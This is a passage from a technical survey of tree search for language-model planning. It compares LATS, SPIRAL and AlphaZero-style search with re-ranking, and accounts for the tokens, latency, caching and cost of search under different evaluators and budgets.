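| Reflexion | 51 | 68.1 | 70.0 | 12 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 39 | 54.4 | 65.8 | 20 |
| RAP | 54 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 40 |
| LATS | 63 | 83.8 | 81.1 | 44 |

On HotPotQA, the environment told the program whether each submitted answer was correct. Real users usually couldn't provide this feedback, because they don't know the answers to the questions they ask. The feedback doesn't explain all of LATS's lead, since picking the best of 50 separate ReAct attempts gave only 38%. But the test had just 100 questions, and the paper reports inconsistent scores for 50 trials, giving Tree of Thoughts 39% in one place and 49% in another, and LATS either 63% or 61%.

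Zhou and colleagues also tested the system on HotPotQA with parts removed or replaced. Without the model's scores, accuracy fell from 63% to 37%, lower than Tree of Thoughts. Replacing Monte Carlo search with depth-first search gave 42%. Removing the reflections lowered accuracy only to 58%, a difference of five questions.

The reflections were weaker still on WebShop, a simulated shop with more than a million real products. Zhou and colleagues found that they were often generic and that the agent tended to get stuck in local minima. LATS fully satisfied the customer's request in 38% of cases, compared with 35% for Reflexion and 32% for the best of 30 ReAct attempts. The test had 50 requests, so each method beat the next by only one or two purchases. LATS had a clearer advantage in matching the requested attributes, with its chosen products matching 75.9% of them, against 64.2% for Reflexion.

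The programming results are weaker evidence about planning than they seem, because LATS was in effect searching over drafts. Each action was a complete program, so LATS skipped the simulation step and used the share of model-written tests that the program passed as the reward. With GPT-4, its lead over Reflexion on HumanEval shrank from 15.7 points to 1.7 (92.7% against 91.0%), as there was little room left to improve.

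### SPIRAL: a planner, a simulator and a critic

SPIRAL again uses a predicted world, so no tool runs during the search, but it omits the rollout. One language model plays three roles under different prompts. The planner suggests the next tool call, the simulator writes a plausible response to it, and the critic scores how sensible the step is.

The reward for a new state is

R = α × (validity score) + (1 − α) × (critic's score)

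With the default α of 0.5, a valid step, which is worth 1, gets a reward of 0.7 if the critic scores it 0.4. Backpropagation averages these rewards up the tree as usual. Every new state therefore gets a score immediately, whereas in a classical search the reward arrives only when a trial ends. But the averages now measure how highly the critic scored the steps in a line of play, rather than how often that line succeeds.

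The planner produces one action per expansion, so the tree can branch only if the program queries the model again at the same state. The sampling temperature is 0.1, which makes the model's output vary little, so a repeated query will often return the same action.

Zhang and colleagues tested SPIRAL on two parts of TaskBench, a benchmark of multi-step tool use. DailyLifeAPIs covers everyday services, and HuggingFace covers machine-learning tools. Across five open-weight models, SPIRAL was always more accurate overall than chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. On DailyLifeAPIs, its lead over the best chain-of-thought variant ranged from 3.5 points with Llama 3.3 to 22.7 with Llama 4 Maverick. SPIRAL made more model calls and took longer, but it used fewer tokens than sampling three or five chains of thought.

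The comparison between SPIRAL and LATS used a cascade, in which each method received only the problems that a single chain of thought had failed to solve. Final accuracy also counted the problems the single chain had solved. On DailyLifeAPIs with Llama 4, the single chain solved about 58% of problems, LATS raised the total to 67.4%, and SPIRAL raised it to 83.6%. This set-up requires knowing which first answers were wrong, and the experiment used the benchmark's answer key to identify them.

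Zhang and colleagues' more revealing tests compared SPIRAL with plain Monte Carlo tree search and with versions of SPIRAL that lacked a component. The figures are overall accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Llama 3.3, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 3.3, HuggingFace | Llama 4, DailyLifeAPIs | Llama 4, HuggingFace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single chain of thought | 94.9 | 92.5 | 58.0 | 76.4 |
| Plain search, 15 iterations | 87.6 | 89.7 | 79.8 | 73.8 |
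| Plain search, 50 iterations | 86.3 | 89.4 | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| SPIRAL, uniform rewards | 88.3 | 89.1 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| SPIRAL, no simulator | 92.9 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 55.3 |
| SPIRAL | 98.4 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 93.0 |

In three of the four columns, plain tree search did worse than a single answer from the same model, and more than tripling the number of iterations barely changed the results. With uniform rewards, which remove the critic's influence, SPIRAL performed about as well as plain search, so the four-step loop contributed little on these tasks without informative rewards. Removing a "validator", which the paper's account of the three roles doesn't cover, had a similar effect. The simulator made a very large difference on HuggingFace but only a modest one on DailyLifeAPIs.

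Extra iterations can also reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues tested a search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero and found that its accuracy on GSM8K and the Game of 24 fell as its search budget grew. Their remedy changes the selection rule to use Gumbel sampling and sequential halving.

### When the plan has a budget

These results give little information about whether the plans had a low total cost. Most language-model planners treat all actions as equally costly, but travellers and schedulers usually have limited money or time. Zhang and Liu (2025) built a cost-augmented Monte Carlo tree search for such problems and tested it on Blocksworld with a limit on the plan's total cost.

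| Blocksworld problems | Cost-augmented search | Language models alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six steps, tight budget | 71–73% | 2% |
| Twelve steps, no budget limit | 4% | 95% (DeepSeek-R1) |

The two rows differ in both plan length and budget, so we can't tell from them how much each contributed to the reversal, though both probably matter.

Blocksworld becomes hard when the number of moves is tightly limited, because the model can't put every block on the table first and has to find a plan close to the shortest one. A plausible plan with two unnecessary moves fails, even if it builds the correct tower.

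The same budget helps a search program, because code can add up the costs exactly and discard any partial plan that exceeds it, which keeps the tree small. In the three-block problem with a cost of 1 per move and a budget of 3, a plan that begins by moving B onto C needs five moves. The program can abandon it after three moves at the latest, and sooner if it has a lower bound on the moves remaining.

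Without a limit, that pruning is lost and the tree also becomes much larger. If every state has three possible moves, there are 729 sequences of six moves and 531,441 sequences of twelve. Even with perfect scores, a program that adds one state per iteration and tries all three moves from a state before going deeper needs at least 16 iterations to add a state six moves down, and at least 34 to add one twelve moves down. UCT needs more because it keeps returning to siblings with few visits. A rollout can reach the goal sooner, but only if the model picks a correct move at every step.

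DeepSeek-R1 can try out moves in its own text before it answers, and in the unlimited version its plan doesn't have to stay within a budget, so its 95% doesn't show that it could meet a tight budget at twelve steps. Gupta and Nau's simple procedure solves every Blocksworld instance, and language models have since written valid plans for problems with hundreds of blocks. The search that scored 4% on twelve-step Blocksworld therefore failed on a task that isn't hard and that a model could do without it.

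The obvious remedy is to ask the model for a complete plan first, run it in a simulator, and start a search only if the plan is invalid or too long. This resembles SPIRAL's cascade, except that in Blocksworld a few lines of code can detect the failures without an answer key.

Models without a search controller also struggle to find low-cost plans. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tool-use tasks where several sequences of calls reach the goal at different costs. The agents often missed the lowest-cost sequence, and even GPT-5 had an exact-match rate below 75% on the hardest tasks.

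Zhang and Liu's paper later became *Cost-Awareness in Tree-Search LLM Planning: A Systematic Study*. It compares depth-first, breadth-first, Monte Carlo and bidirectional search (which works from the start and the goal at once). More search did not reliably lower the cost of the plans. Monte Carlo tree search found the lowest-cost plan most often on short problems, while bidirectional search had the best overall success rate and efficiency.

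Extra iterations may not lead to lower-cost plans, partly because of the reward. If every plan within the budget earns 1, the reward doesn't distinguish a plan that costs 6 from one that costs 8. A designer can include cost in the reward, for example as 1 minus the share of the budget spent. With a budget of 10, the two plans then earn 0.4 and 0.2, but this difference is small compared with the exploration term. If two actions always return those rewards, UCT with w = 1 spends about 14 of its first 50 visits on the higher-cost one. In a deep tree, it spends a similar share of visits on higher-cost actions at many states.

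## How many tokens and how much time does a search use?

If a search calls the proposer once and the evaluator b times per expansion, N expansions take N(1 + b) model calls. For example, a search that makes 50 expansions and scores four candidate actions each time makes 250 calls. If each call uses 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the search uses 375,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens.

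*When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, 2026) lists prices for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices the search costs $1.19, which is what 250 single calls of the same size would cost. Output makes up 6% of the tokens but 21% of the cost.

At two seconds a call, the search takes 500 seconds if the calls run one after another. But the four evaluations in an expansion don't depend on each other, so the program can send them together. Each expansion then takes four seconds, two for the proposal and two for the evaluations, and the whole search takes 200 seconds and uses the same number of tokens.

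The search method also determines whether expansions can run in parallel. A* needs the latest scores to pick the next state, so its 50 expansions run in sequence. A breadth-first program that keeps the best five states at each depth can expand all five at once, so it finishes 50 expansions in about ten rounds, or 40 seconds. Adding an eight-call rollout after each expansion, like the one in the previous section, adds 400 calls. The calls within a rollout must run in sequence, and if the rollouts also run one at a time, they add 800 seconds.

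The formula covers only model calls. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds separate terms for tools, memory access and retries. A slow simulator or web search can easily take longer than the model calls.

### Memory in the prompt

The system pays again at every call for any working memory it keeps in the prompt. Take an agent that works in a simple loop, without a tree. Its basic prompt has p tokens and each step adds s tokens of history, so step t reads p + s(t − 1) tokens. Over T steps it reads

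T·p + s·T(T − 1)/2

With T = 50, p = 1,500 and s = 300, the prompts total 442,500 tokens, compared with 75,000 if the agent never reread its history. The last prompt alone has 16,200 tokens. Doubling the number of steps to 100 raises the total to 1,635,000, or 3.7 times as much. The growth in this loop is quadratic, although Yang and colleagues describe the resource use of agents as exponential.

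A tree search can read the same history several times, because more than one call may include it. For example, LATS sends its stored failures and reflections to both the proposer and the evaluator. If the 50-expansion search added 300 tokens to its record after every expansion and sent the whole record with all five calls, it would read 2.2 million tokens, almost six times as many as before.

A closed list kept in ordinary code uses no tokens, and Li points out that storing the actions and simulated results already generated for a state saves the calls that would produce them again. If the program recognises that ten of the 50 expansions would repeat earlier ones, the list saves 50 calls, a fifth of the total.

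Another option is to replace the history with a summary. With a 1,000-token summary in every prompt, the 50-step loop reads 125,000 tokens, plus those used to write and update the summary. Yang and colleagues note that heavy compression may drop information needed for a later decision.

### Reusing computation for repeated text

Most of the text in a search's prompts is the same from call to call, and a server can avoid reprocessing it. A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt and computes a set of numbers for each token, called keys and values, that are used in processing later tokens. In the second, called decoding, it writes the output one token at a time, using the stored keys and values (the KV cache) for every token. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, the server can reuse the stored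 keys and values for those tokens and skip that part of the prefill.

Providers offer prompt caching for repeated input. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), it can cut the price of that input to about a tenth of the standard rate and reduce latency by up to 80%.

A prompt must match the cached text from the first token, so a timestamp at the top prevents any reuse. A search prompt should therefore begin with the instructions and the problem, continue with the partial plan, and end with whatever differs between sibling states. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports expiry times between five minutes and 24 hours and minimum prompt lengths of typically 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Even in this order, the 1,500-token prompts in the example would be too short for some models' caches.

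Lumer and colleagues measured the effect of caching on an agent that answers research questions by searching the web. They ran 40 sessions for each of four models under each caching arrangement, with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions. With the best arrangement for each model, caching cut the cost by 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 80% for GPT-5.2, and the time until the first output token fell by 6% to 31%. For GPT-4o, the first token arrived 30.9% sooner when only the standing instructions were cached, but 8.8% later when the entire conversation was cached. They think the likely cause of the delay is the overhead of storing tool results that change from session to session.

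*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that repeatedly revised its answer to a database-query task. Over three rounds, caching lowered the cost by up to 28% but hardly changed the latency.

Caching can also cancel the savings from summaries. In the 50-step loop, each prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so only 16,200 of the 442,500 input tokens are new. If the rest cost a tenth of the normal price, the input costs as much as 58,830 full-price tokens. A summary that the agent rewrites at every step gets no discount. With the basic prompt cached and the summary at full price, the input costs as much as 58,850 full-price tokens, before counting the cost of writing the summaries. The summary therefore saves nothing at 50 steps, but at 100 steps it cuts the input cost from the equivalent of 191,580 full-price tokens to 116,350.

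The server still uses energy on cached tokens, even when they are billed at a discount. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) gives energy figures for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the median request from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. That request had 68,000 tokens of context, 63,000 of them cached. Caching cut the prefill energy by 93% and the total by a factor of 2.7, but the request still used 4.8 times as much energy as a non-agentic one. The server has to read the stored keys and values for the full context each time it generates a token. One additional output token took 2.35 joules instead of 0.20.

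### Cheaper evaluators

In the worked example, 200 of the 250 calls are evaluations, so a cheaper evaluator saves more than a cheaper proposer. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami list GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, about a seventeenth of GPT-4o's prices. The table shows what the 50-expansion search would cost with and without GPT-4o-mini. The rows with caching assume that 1,200 of the 1,500 input tokens in each call are cached and cost a tenth of the usual price.

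| Version of the search | Input tokens | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o for everything | 375,000 | $1.19 |
| Same, with caching | 375,000 | $0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini as evaluator | 375,000 | $0.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini as evaluator, with caching | 375,000 | $0.13 |
| GPT-4o for everything, full search record in each prompt | 2,212,500 | $5.78 |

An evaluator that takes little compute to run can still increase the total compute if it makes the search longer. Li cites a finding that tree search can be 10 to 20 times slower than repeated revision, especially when the evaluator is less than 90% accurate.

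### Why equal token counts can take different times

When a graphics processor (GPU) generates text, its speed usually depends on how fast it can move data from memory, not how fast it can calculate. For every token, it has to load the model's weights and the KV cache. Batching helps because several branches can share one load of the weights. Each branch still needs its own keys and values, except for the text it shares with other branches.

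Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ETS*, ran three search methods, each with a width of 256 continuations, on 100 mathematics problems. The methods made similar numbers of model calls and did similar amounts of arithmetic, but one of them, REBASE, took substantially longer than ordinary beam search, which keeps only the best few branches at each step. REBASE spreads its samples over more varied branches, which have less text in common, so their KV caches take up more memory. Once the caches no longer fit, the server has to split the batch and load the weights again for each part, or discard some keys and values and recompute them later.

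The varied branches also make REBASE more accurate, so pruning them blindly would reduce its accuracy. Hooper and colleagues observed that many branches differ only in wording. For example, two solutions may both start by defining average speed as distance divided by time, but phrase it differently. Their program groups the latest steps by meaning, then selects branches that together score well with the evaluator, cover many of the groups and keep the tree small. With a 34-billion-parameter model, this shrank the KV cache by a factor of 1.8 and raised throughput, the number of problems finished per unit of time, by a factor of 1.4. Accuracy was 52.8%, versus 52.0% for REBASE.

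*ArborKV* (2026) addresses the same memory problem. Backtracking makes it worse because the program may return to a branch whose cache the server has already dropped. The paper's tests report peak GPU memory, the peak number of cached tokens and latency separately.

### What has to happen in order

Monte Carlo tree search is particularly hard to speed up. Each token in a rollout depends on the tokens before it, and the selection formula requires the results of earlier rollouts to determine where the next one starts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) relaxed the second dependency in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* by launching several rollouts before the earlier ones had finished.

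Kim and colleagues count unfinished rollouts as visits so that rollouts launched together don't all start in the same place. In the UCT example from the previous section, action *a* averaged 0.7 after eight visits and action *b* 0.5 after two. Without this correction, four rollouts launched at once would all go to *b*. If each pending rollout counts as a visit, the first three go to *b* and the fourth goes to *a*. The program still makes these choices before it has the results of the pending rollouts.

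Parallel rollouts shorten the wait for one user but don't reduce the computation, and on a busy server the extra work delays everyone else. So Kim and colleagues also stop searches early. They use a rule from earlier work that ends the search when a solution scores high enough, and add their own rule that ends it when every branch is below the acceptance threshold. Further search can't produce an acceptable solution at that point, because they score a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, none of which exceeds 1, so adding steps never raises the score.

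That strict condition stopped the search on only about 5% of the problems in a 500-problem mathematics set. Kim and colleagues loosened it by ignoring branches whose first step had scored poorly, since these rarely recovered. The looser rule can stop the search on a problem that further search would have solved. Even the strict rule depends on the evaluator's accuracy, because the program stops sooner if the evaluator underrates the one correct branch.

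Kim and colleagues built these methods into vLLM, a program for serving language models, and tested them with two open models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their main measure was 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish. This latency fell by a factor of up to 2.83 compared with sequential Monte Carlo search, and throughput rose by a factor of up to 2.44. On average, stopping on success reduced the latency by a factor of 1.38, and adding the rule for hopeless searches raised the factor to 1.49. Parallel rollouts reduced latency by a further factor of 1.07, for a total of about 1.6.

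In one of the four combinations of model and test set, parallel rollouts cut throughput to 0.8 times what early stopping alone achieved. Most of those problems needed only a few rollouts, so the additional ones mainly slowed other requests. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on the 500-problem set. On a set of 40 competition problems, the larger model's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 65.0%, a difference of three problems. Kim and colleagues attribute such swings to numerical noise, which is plausible, but 40 problems are too few to tell.

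Researchers disagree about whether Monte Carlo search is slower than beam search in practice. Hooper and colleagues consider beam search and similar methods more efficient because these methods extend many branches at once. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, beam search's 99th-percentile latency was 1.64 times that of sequential Monte Carlo search. This is probably because the server was handling many requests, and beam search generated more tokens per problem, which made other requests wait. For one user on an idle machine, running branches in parallel would matter more.

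### Forty questions, timed

Ghoshal and Al-Bustami compared one-shot answers with an agent that writes a plan, carries it out with tools, and then either answers or revises the plan. The comparison is a useful measure of how much time extra steps add, although the agent isn't doing a tree search because it follows one plan at a time.

On Event-QA, a set of questions about events, the agent could query DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 47.5% to 67.5%, and its average time per question from about 8 seconds to about 317. The final figures cover 40 questions, so the agent answered 27 correctly instead of 19, and each additional correct answer took almost 26 minutes of extra running time. GPT-4o-mini with a simpler Wikipedia search also gained 20 points, from 35% to 55%, but took about 84 seconds per question instead of 7, or about six and a half extra minutes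 per additional correct answer.

The one-shot model had no tools, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of looking things up. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami had also used half of the 40 questions to tune the agent's prompts.

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change a poster's opinion, one-shot answers did best. GPT-4o-mini scored 75% in about 6 seconds with one-shot answers, compared with 50% in 150 to 216 seconds with planning and web search. GPT-4o's score fell from 70% to 40% with the same switch. These scores are a weak measure of persuasion, because a reply counted as correct if it shared enough words with a human reply. A reply full of facts from the web could fail because it used different words.

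Ghoshal and Al-Bustami recommend starting with a one-shot answer from a small model and adding retrieval and planning only where the task needs them. Both models are well out of date, and current ones would need different amounts of time and probably make different mistakes, but the advice doesn't depend on the exact figures.

### What a fair comparison reports

The experiments with ToolChain*, LLM-A* and Q* don't measure cost in the same way, which makes their results hard to compare. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, propose a common scheme. They split the total cost into generation and evaluation, and then split evaluation into three parts:

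total = generation + signals + control + decision

Signals are the scores that evaluators produce. Control is deciding where to search next and when to stop, and decision is choosing the final answer. The total includes everything the system does on the problem, even abandoned branches and warm-up runs. It excludes latency, throughput and peak memory because they aren't amounts of work that can be added together. Hariri and colleagues want papers to report them separately.

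By this standard, equal numbers of samples don't make a fair comparison. In Hariri and colleagues' own data, 16% of the responses from the model gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort ran into the limit of 81,920 tokens, while none did at low effort. The final choice can be expensive too. A method that compares every pair among 80 candidate answers needs 3,160 comparisons. (Hariri and colleagues plot some of their own results against the number of candidates and state that this leaves out the verifier's computation.)

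A program that generates 80 complete answers and then discards the 60 least confident has still used the tokens and time for all 80. It saves tokens and time only if it uses what it has generated so far to decide when to stop. An experiment that applies several selection rules to one stored set of answers can therefore show which rule chooses best, but not how much generation a stopping rule would have saved.

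Yang and colleagues describe two sensible ways to compare methods. One can give each method the same limit on tokens or time and compare success rates, or set a target success rate and compare the tokens or time each method needs to reach it. The tokens and time used for one-off work, such as having a model write search code, need a separate entry that also gives the number of problems that will share the code.

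### Falling prices

Any dollar figure for a search goes out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

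Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance drops by 66% a quarter when that level is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

If its price fell 13-fold each year, the 50-expansion search would go from $1.19 to 9 cents after one year and to less than a cent after two. A single call would get cheaper at the same rate, so the search would still cost 250 times as much as a single call.

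Lower token prices don't necessarily make the search faster. Even with evaluations running in parallel, the program has to wait 100 times in sequence, once for a proposal and once for a batch of evaluations in each of the 50 expansions. Cheaper tokens allow more branches at once, but the program still needs the scores from the first expansion before it can choose the second. To finish in 20 seconds instead of 200, each call would have to take 0.2 seconds, or the search would have to use a tenth as many rounds.

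## Does search beat simpler methods given the same budget?

Repeated sampling, the simplest way to use a large token budget, has the model answer the same question many times. Re-ranking then returns the answer that the evaluator scores highest. Iterative correction has the model revise one answer over several rounds. At equal budgets, plain tree search has usually done no better than re-ranking. Its clearest advantages over re-ranking came on tasks where the evaluator had unusually good information.

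### How accurate the evaluator has to be

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how much each method depends on the evaluator. CodeLlama-13B, a small coding model, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and short Python programs for GSM8K. The tree search built each query one clause at a time and each program one line at a time. It scored each partial program by having the model complete it and then evaluating the result.

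The first experiment simulated an evaluator with access to the right answers. It computed a candidate's true score *s*, between 0 and 1, then returned *s* with probability τ and 1 − *s* otherwise. At τ = 0.9, about one score in ten was inverted.

Re-ranking improved steadily as τ rose. Tree search did worse than both other methods at τ = 0.8 and below, but improved sharply at 0.9 and outperformed both. Iterative correction was usually indistinguishable from re-ranking until τ reached 1.

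Tree search relies on the evaluator more than re-ranking does. It uses the scores to decide what to write next, so when a wrong partial program scores well, the search keeps extending it and rarely explores the alternatives. Re-ranking uses the scores only once, after all the candidates exist.

The second experiment used language models as evaluators. The table gives the percentage of correct queries on Spider, where a single answer without search scored 62.3%. Pairwise accuracy is how often the evaluator scored a correct query above a wrong one.

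| Evaluator | Pairwise accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 58.3 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the query's output | 90.0 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 66.0 |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, shown the query's output | 88.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Perfect (simulated) | 100 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 90% in the second row, yet tree search still didn't perform best. The two 90% figures measure different things, since one is a rate of flipped scores and the other comes from a fixed set of pairs. In a live search, the evaluator also scores candidates unlike those in the fixed set. So 90% is only a rough guide, and reaching it doesn't guarantee a gain.

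Even a perfect evaluator has limits if it can score only finished work. On Bird, with a perfect evaluator, iterative correction scored 32.7% and tree search 29.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 12 of the 25 cases that only iterative correction solved, tree search had picked the wrong partial query from several with equal scores. Such ties can occur early in the search, when no completed query is correct yet and every partial query scores zero.

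Chen and colleagues describe tree search as at least 10 to 20 times slower than re-ranking and iterative correction. With real evaluators on Bird, it took about 15 to 23 times as long as re-ranking but only 3 to 10 times as long as iterative correction. The experiment matched the number of samples per step, not total tokens, so tree search used more computation and still did not outperform the other two methods.

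### What better evaluators have changed

One evaluator in the 2024 experiments, GPT-4-Turbo, judged 93.8% of the GSM8K pairs correctly, but it was too expensive to use in the searches. Researchers have since turned to process reward models, evaluators trained to score the individual steps of a solution.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) paired a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math, with its own process reward model. Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, re-ranking eight answers averaged 72.7% accuracy, while beam search scored up to 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. Neither search method was significantly worse than re-ranking, but both generated considerably more tokens.

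Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, reached only 46.0%. It depends most heavily on the scores of partial solutions, which were the least reliable. The correlation between the scores and whether the answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search avoided much of this problem by using only the scores of finished solutions.

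At least one of the eight sampled answers was correct 79.8% of the time, so perfect re-ranking would have gained seven points without tree search. That gain is far larger than the differences between actual re-ranking and the better search methods.

These results come from one model and one evaluator, and newer evaluators may do better. But *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still lists evaluator accuracy of at least 90% as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search. Wei and colleagues also name reward quality and compute as the two main bottlenecks.

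### Why more search can lower accuracy

A larger search gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. Suppose one candidate is right, and its true score is higher than the wrong ones' by two standard deviations of the evaluator's random error. The right candidate outscores a single wrong one 92% of the time. It comes first against nine wrong candidates 67% of the time, and against 99 only 32%, because one of them is likely to score high by chance.

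Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, turn this into a lower bound for a search that keeps one partial solution per step. With *R* candidates that can still lead to a correct answer and *W* that can't,

P(wrong choice) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^R × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^W]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random error, Γ is the largest lead that any right candidate has over any wrong one before the error is added, and Φ is the normal distribution function. The number λ sets a cutoff score. The first factor is the chance that every right candidate falls below the cutoff, and the second is a lower bound on the chance that at least one wrong candidate exceeds it. The full bound holds for every λ, so one can choose the λ that makes it largest. Adding wrong candidates raises the second factor.

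But sampling more usually produces more right candidates too. Under the same assumptions, a right candidate comes first 67% of the time when there are one right and nine wrong, and 93% of the time when there are ten right and 90 wrong. Random errors of this kind therefore don't explain why accuracy would fall as independent samples accumulate.

Systematic errors in the evaluator can explain why re-ranking sometimes becomes less accurate as the sample grows. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, 79% are wrong in ways the evaluator detects, and 1% are deceptive, meaning they are wrong but always get the top score. Re-ranking succeeds if the sample contains a right answer and no deceptive ones. Its accuracy is 20% with one answer, 81% with ten and 37% with a hundred. It drops because a sample of a hundred usually contains a deceptive answer.

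At every step of a tree search, wrong partial solutions can outscore the right ones, so the risk of discarding the right ones compounds with depth, as RAP's errors in predicting states do. Keeping several partial solutions at each step helps because the search then loses all the right ones only if several wrong ones outscore them. This doesn't help much when the wrong ones are near-copies that share the same inflated score.

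Joo and Klabjan therefore subtract a penalty for similarity when choosing which partial solutions to keep. A pair's total is the sum of its two scores minus B × √(2 + 2k), where B sets the strength of the penalty and *k* runs from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. If two near-copies score 0.90 and 0.88, and an unrelated solution scores 0.80, then with B = 0.2 the near-copies total about 1.38. Pairing the 0.90 solution with the unrelated one gives about 1.42, so the program keeps that more varied pair. The penalty improved searches guided by process reward models by 17% to 35% on average, and the method beat the others in 14 of 16 settings.

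The tendency also appears in experiments. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. On GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On the harder MATH problems, beam search with another type of evaluator fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

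Beam search did worse even though it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept, and the count of finished solutions leaves out the discarded steps. Yu and colleagues analyzed the failures more closely and found that in 77% to 89% of them, the model had proposed a usable step but the evaluator had rejected it.

Coverage overstates what repeated sampling achieves on ordinary mathematics questions, because someone still has to pick out the correct solution. In Blocksworld, though, a simulator can do that without error, so coverage equals accuracy. A check on finished plans that takes little compute therefore makes repeated sampling a much stronger alternative to search.

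### A search that got worse, and a repair

The decline that Ugadiarov and colleagues found in AlphaZero-style search had a different cause. This kind of search replaces rollouts with a value network trained to estimate a partial solution's chance of success. Its selection rule resembles UCT but also favours actions that the model considers more probable. After the simulations, it tends to take the most visited action.

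The experiments used Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, fine-tuned on GSM8K and the Game of 24. In the search trees that led to wrong answers, most visits went to a few actions. A bigger budget increased the imbalance, and when the program made its final choice, it ignored alternatives it had barely tried.

The fix, ReSCALE, changes how the program allocates simulations among the first actions. It starts with Gumbel sampling. For each action, the program draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1, computes the noise g = −ln(−ln u), and adds it to the logarithm of the action's probability. Picking the action with the highest total is the same as sampling one action from the model's probabilities. Picking the top eight gives eight different actions, while still favouring the probable ones.

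Sequential halving then divides the simulations among these actions. With eight actions and 24 simulations, it works as follows:

1. Give each of the eight actions one simulation and drop the four with the lowest scores.
2. Give each of the remaining four actions two simulations and drop two.
3. Give each of the last two actions four simulations and choose the better one.

Each round divides eight simulations equally among the surviving actions, so an early leader can't receive the whole budget. The scores combine the noise, the model's probability and the estimated value.

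The table gives average accuracy in per cent over several settings of tree width, depth and number of simulations.

| Task and budget in tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 500–2,000 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| GSM8K, 6,000–8,000 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| GSM8K, 16,000–18,000 | 53.6 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24, 200–2,000 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Game of 24, 2,000–4,000 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| Game of 24, 4,000–6,000 | 82.9 | 85.3 |

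ReSCALE stops the decline, but it gains little from the extra tokens. On GSM8K, the last 10,000 tokens raised accuracy by half a point, which is less than the variation between settings. Most of the improvement came from sequential halving. In a separate GSM8K test, removing it lowered accuracy by 4.7 points from 60.1%, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

The same experiments contain one of the strongest results in favour of search. Re-ranking 32 answers to the Game of 24 used about 2,500 tokens and scored 54.1%, about 30 points below either search method at a similar budget. All three methods used a value network trained on that game as the evaluator. On GSM8K, re-ranking scored 53.4% with 3,500 tokens, slightly below tree search, which used 2,000 or fewer. Ugadiarov and colleagues ran re-ranking at only one budget per task, so the results don't show whether more samples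 would have closed the gap.

### Budgets of 10,000 to 30,000 tokens

In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) gave every method the same limit on output tokens. A standard tree search uses such a limit only to decide when to stop, so it may open new branches near the end and run out of tokens before it finishes any of them.

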